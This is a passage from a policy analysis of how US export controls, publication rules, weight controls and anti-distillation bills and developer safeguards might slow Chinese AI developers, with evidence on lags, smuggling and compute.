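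Renting chips abroad may also have shortened the measured lag of three to eight months. If Chinese developers trained important models in Malaysian data centres, they could still use restricted hardware during the period measured. We therefore can't infer from the short lag that chips hardly matter, or that the controls worked well as enforced.

Amodei thinks companies might be able to hide $1 billion of smuggled chips, but that $10 billion would be difficult to hide and $100 billion harder still. Renting chips abroad avoids much of this problem because they never have to enter China.

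Smuggling threatens the aim of keeping developers below a fixed level of capability much more than the aim of keeping them behind the leaders. A cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3 would cost about $61 million, a small fraction of the amount Amodei thinks companies could hide. A few thousand smuggled chips could therefore be enough to reach an older, fixed level of capability. Keeping up with leaders that use hundreds of thousands of chips would require much more smuggling, which would be harder to hide.

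## Can governments or developers restrict the methods, weights and outputs themselves?

Chip controls don't stop a developer from reading papers, downloading open weights or training on a rival's outputs (distillation). US export rules barely restrict published methods, nobody ever had to comply with the one control on model weights, and Congress is still debating what to do about distillation. Developers can restrict their own methods, weights and outputs, and have already begun to do so.

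### Why export rules don't cover published methods

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, cover technical information as well as goods, but they exclude anything already published. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, information counts as published once people can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or presenting it at an open conference is enough. The exclusion also covers sending an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author or journal editor, if the sender means to publish it. An American company can therefore post a paper on a better training method, and a Chinese developer can use it, without anyone needing a licence.

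The next section of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, protects research before it is published. It covers work whose results are ordinarily published, if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. If a company decides to keep a result secret, this protection ends and the EAR can apply, though whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology, the recipient and the country. The government therefore has more legal power over methods that developers already keep secret than over those they publish.

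BIS could try to write an exception for AI training methods into its rule on published information. The rule already has two exceptions, for certain encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun. But both cover code or files that a machine can use, while a ban on training papers would cover written explanations of ideas.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, is a bigger obstacle. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", meaning restrictions imposed before publication, and a licence requirement for research papers would be one. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed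 the rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

The US government can sometimes get a court to block publication, at least briefly. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. An order against a paper on AI training methods would fail in the same way if a developer in another country published the method.

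### What happens when developers publish less

A developer can keep its own methods secret without a new law. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the architecture and main training settings. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

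Six months is longer than rivals have needed to work out some methods for themselves. OpenAI never published how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek matched the model at competition mathematics four months after OpenAI previewed it. Missing details do slow followers down, as the ByteDance and Tsinghua team found with DeepSeek's published algorithm, but the team still beat DeepSeek's score within about two months.

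The leading American developers also have little left to withhold, because they already say almost nothing about how they train their best models. Even if they stopped publishing altogether, followers could still read DeepSeek's papers on V3, R1 and V4. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article on the American response to distillation, cites an analysis of how Chinese developers pick up new techniques from each other's papers and open-weight models. US rules on American companies can't easily stop this.

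Much of the harm from secrecy falls on people who aren't rivals. University researchers can't test a method they have never seen, and outsiders struggle to estimate a model's training compute. Developers would also find it hard to hold back useful methods while still sharing safety research. For example, training models on people's preferences between answers began partly as safety research and became a standard part of post-training. A few months of secrecy may be justified for an unusually powerful method, but secrecy seems a poor general policy because it delays rivals only briefly and harms science for longer.

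### The control on model weights

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 dealt mainly with chips, but it also created an export control on model weights. The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that exporting such weights to any country would generally have required a licence. The control also included a "foreign direct product rule", which extends American export rules to things that companies make abroad with American technology, so it could have covered weights trained abroad on American chips.

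BIS was concerned that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons. It gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

The 10²⁶ threshold would soon have missed important models. It would probably have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which was better at many tasks and seems to have taken less compute to train. As methods improve, increasingly capable models can be trained with less compute than a fixed threshold.

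The rule also left out open-weight models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. A government would face the same difficulty controlling those as it does with papers, because weights that anyone can download are much like published information. It would also have no power over weights that Alibaba or Moonshot AI publishes in China.

More recently, the US government has offered companies help with security. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to partner with willing companies within 120 days. The government may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff and improve data centre security.

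Better security protects a leading developer from theft, which could wipe out its lead overnight, but it doesn't stop a follower from training its own model, as DeepSeek did with R1, or from starting with open weights.

### Washington's response to distillation

A developer that sells access to its model has to let customers see the answers, so it can't keep them secret as it does the weights. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models in a memorandum, NSTM-4. The Office's director, Michael Kratsios, promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

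The memorandum is only a policy statement, and the government announced no sanctions with it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Kratsios conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Just Security.

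In July the White House went further and accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Fable 5 was less than two months old when Moonshot announced K3, so its answers could have helped with K3's post-training but probably came too late for most of the pre-training.

Existing law works poorly against foreign distillers. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, explains that American prosecutors can rarely enforce the computer fraud law against people abroad. Under trade secret law, a company would have to prove a link between particular outputs and the abilities of the rival's model, which is difficult.

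The main attempt to fill this gap is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced on 15 April, it defines a "model extraction attack" as using a closed American model without authorisation to build or improve another model. The user must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, timing and pattern of the questions. The bill then sets out these steps:

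1. Within 180 days, the government identifies the foreign companies responsible and the middlemen who supply them with fraudulent accounts.
2. The State Department publishes a list of the attackers.
3. Within 210 days, officials vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can't receive certain American technology without a licence. Only attacks after the first assessment count for this vote.
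4. The president may freeze the attackers' property in the United States, but doesn't have to.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying it out would cost about $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before a new Congress begins in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

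A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act from October, is much milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open developers.

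One of its sponsors, Representative Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5% to 10% of the spending. Denain and Wu's figures also show a spending gap, with MiniMax spending about 3% as much as OpenAI on research compute and Z.ai about 4%, but distillation had not replaced the two companies' own research.

It is also unclear how much the Entity List would deter anyone. The US government added Zhipu AI to it in January 2025, but in a September 2026 report Anthropic still accused the company of distilling Claude. Freezing a company's property might hurt it more, but mainly if it has assets or business in the United States.

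### Objections to restricting distillation

Distillation is a standard technique, and even open projects such as Olmo 3 rely on it. The bill therefore exempts any training that the model's owner allows, but this means a private company's terms of service determine what counts as an attack. The Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports concerns that such terms vary between companies and can change often. It describes a narrower definition that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

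The same article warns that the government might put a company on its public list largely because an American competitor accused it. Critics want a public summary of the evidence in each case, along with explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

Researchers have some reason to worry. A safety researcher may send a model thousands of questions about one skill, as a distiller does. Under the bill as introduced, a foreign university could count as an "entity of concern" if it trained a small model on the answers in breach of the model's terms of use, even if the university was in a country friendly to the United States.

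Sanctions could also hurt American companies. Just Security points out that cloud providers would have to screen more customers, and that full sanctions would raise hard questions for firms whose products use Chinese open-weight models. Some of those firms chose the models because the licences allowed almost any use.

American developers' own use of other people's work weakens their moral case. Media organisations and artists are suing several of them for training on their work without permission. According to an analysis published by Fudan University in China, the new measures are a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

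### Limits that developers set themselves

Developers can act faster than Congress, and they can block an account without proving a case in court. But distillers are hard to tell apart from customers. In February, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A programmer who uses Claude heavily could also reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account. Stricter identity checks would catch more of these accounts but would also inconvenience more honest users.

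Developers could also catch more distillers by sharing information about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that they share little about distillation because they don't know what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange. Official guidance could fix this fairly easily. In 2014, the US government issued similar guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks.

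Developers can also show less of each output, as OpenAI did when it hid o1's full reasoning. This didn't stop DeepSeek from building R1, and it left customers with less to check when o1 made a mistake.

The strictest limit is to withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Rivals without access can't collect the model's answers, but the developer gives up most of the income from it, and many outside researchers can't test it. The benefit may also be brief. Within about three months of announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's index, so distillers could then get answers from a similarly capable model.

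### Which restriction would slow a follower most?

Limits on outputs probably matter more to a follower than limits on methods or weights. A stronger model's answers can save a follower compute and work on training data. Hiding the leaders' methods usually delays a follower by months, and protecting weights only prevents theft.

Some evidence suggests that blocking distillation works. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

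The same article suggests that losing compute would hurt more. Z.ai had still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new rule on overseas data centres could delay it until 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and a company running late may prefer to blame American restrictions. But they fit the other evidence that compute is the input followers lack most, and restrictions on methods, weights or outputs don't reduce their compute.

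A Chinese developer that loses access to Claude and GPT can still use the best Chinese open-weight model as a teacher. That would help a smaller company catch up with Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it would help those two much less because they need a teacher stronger than their own models.
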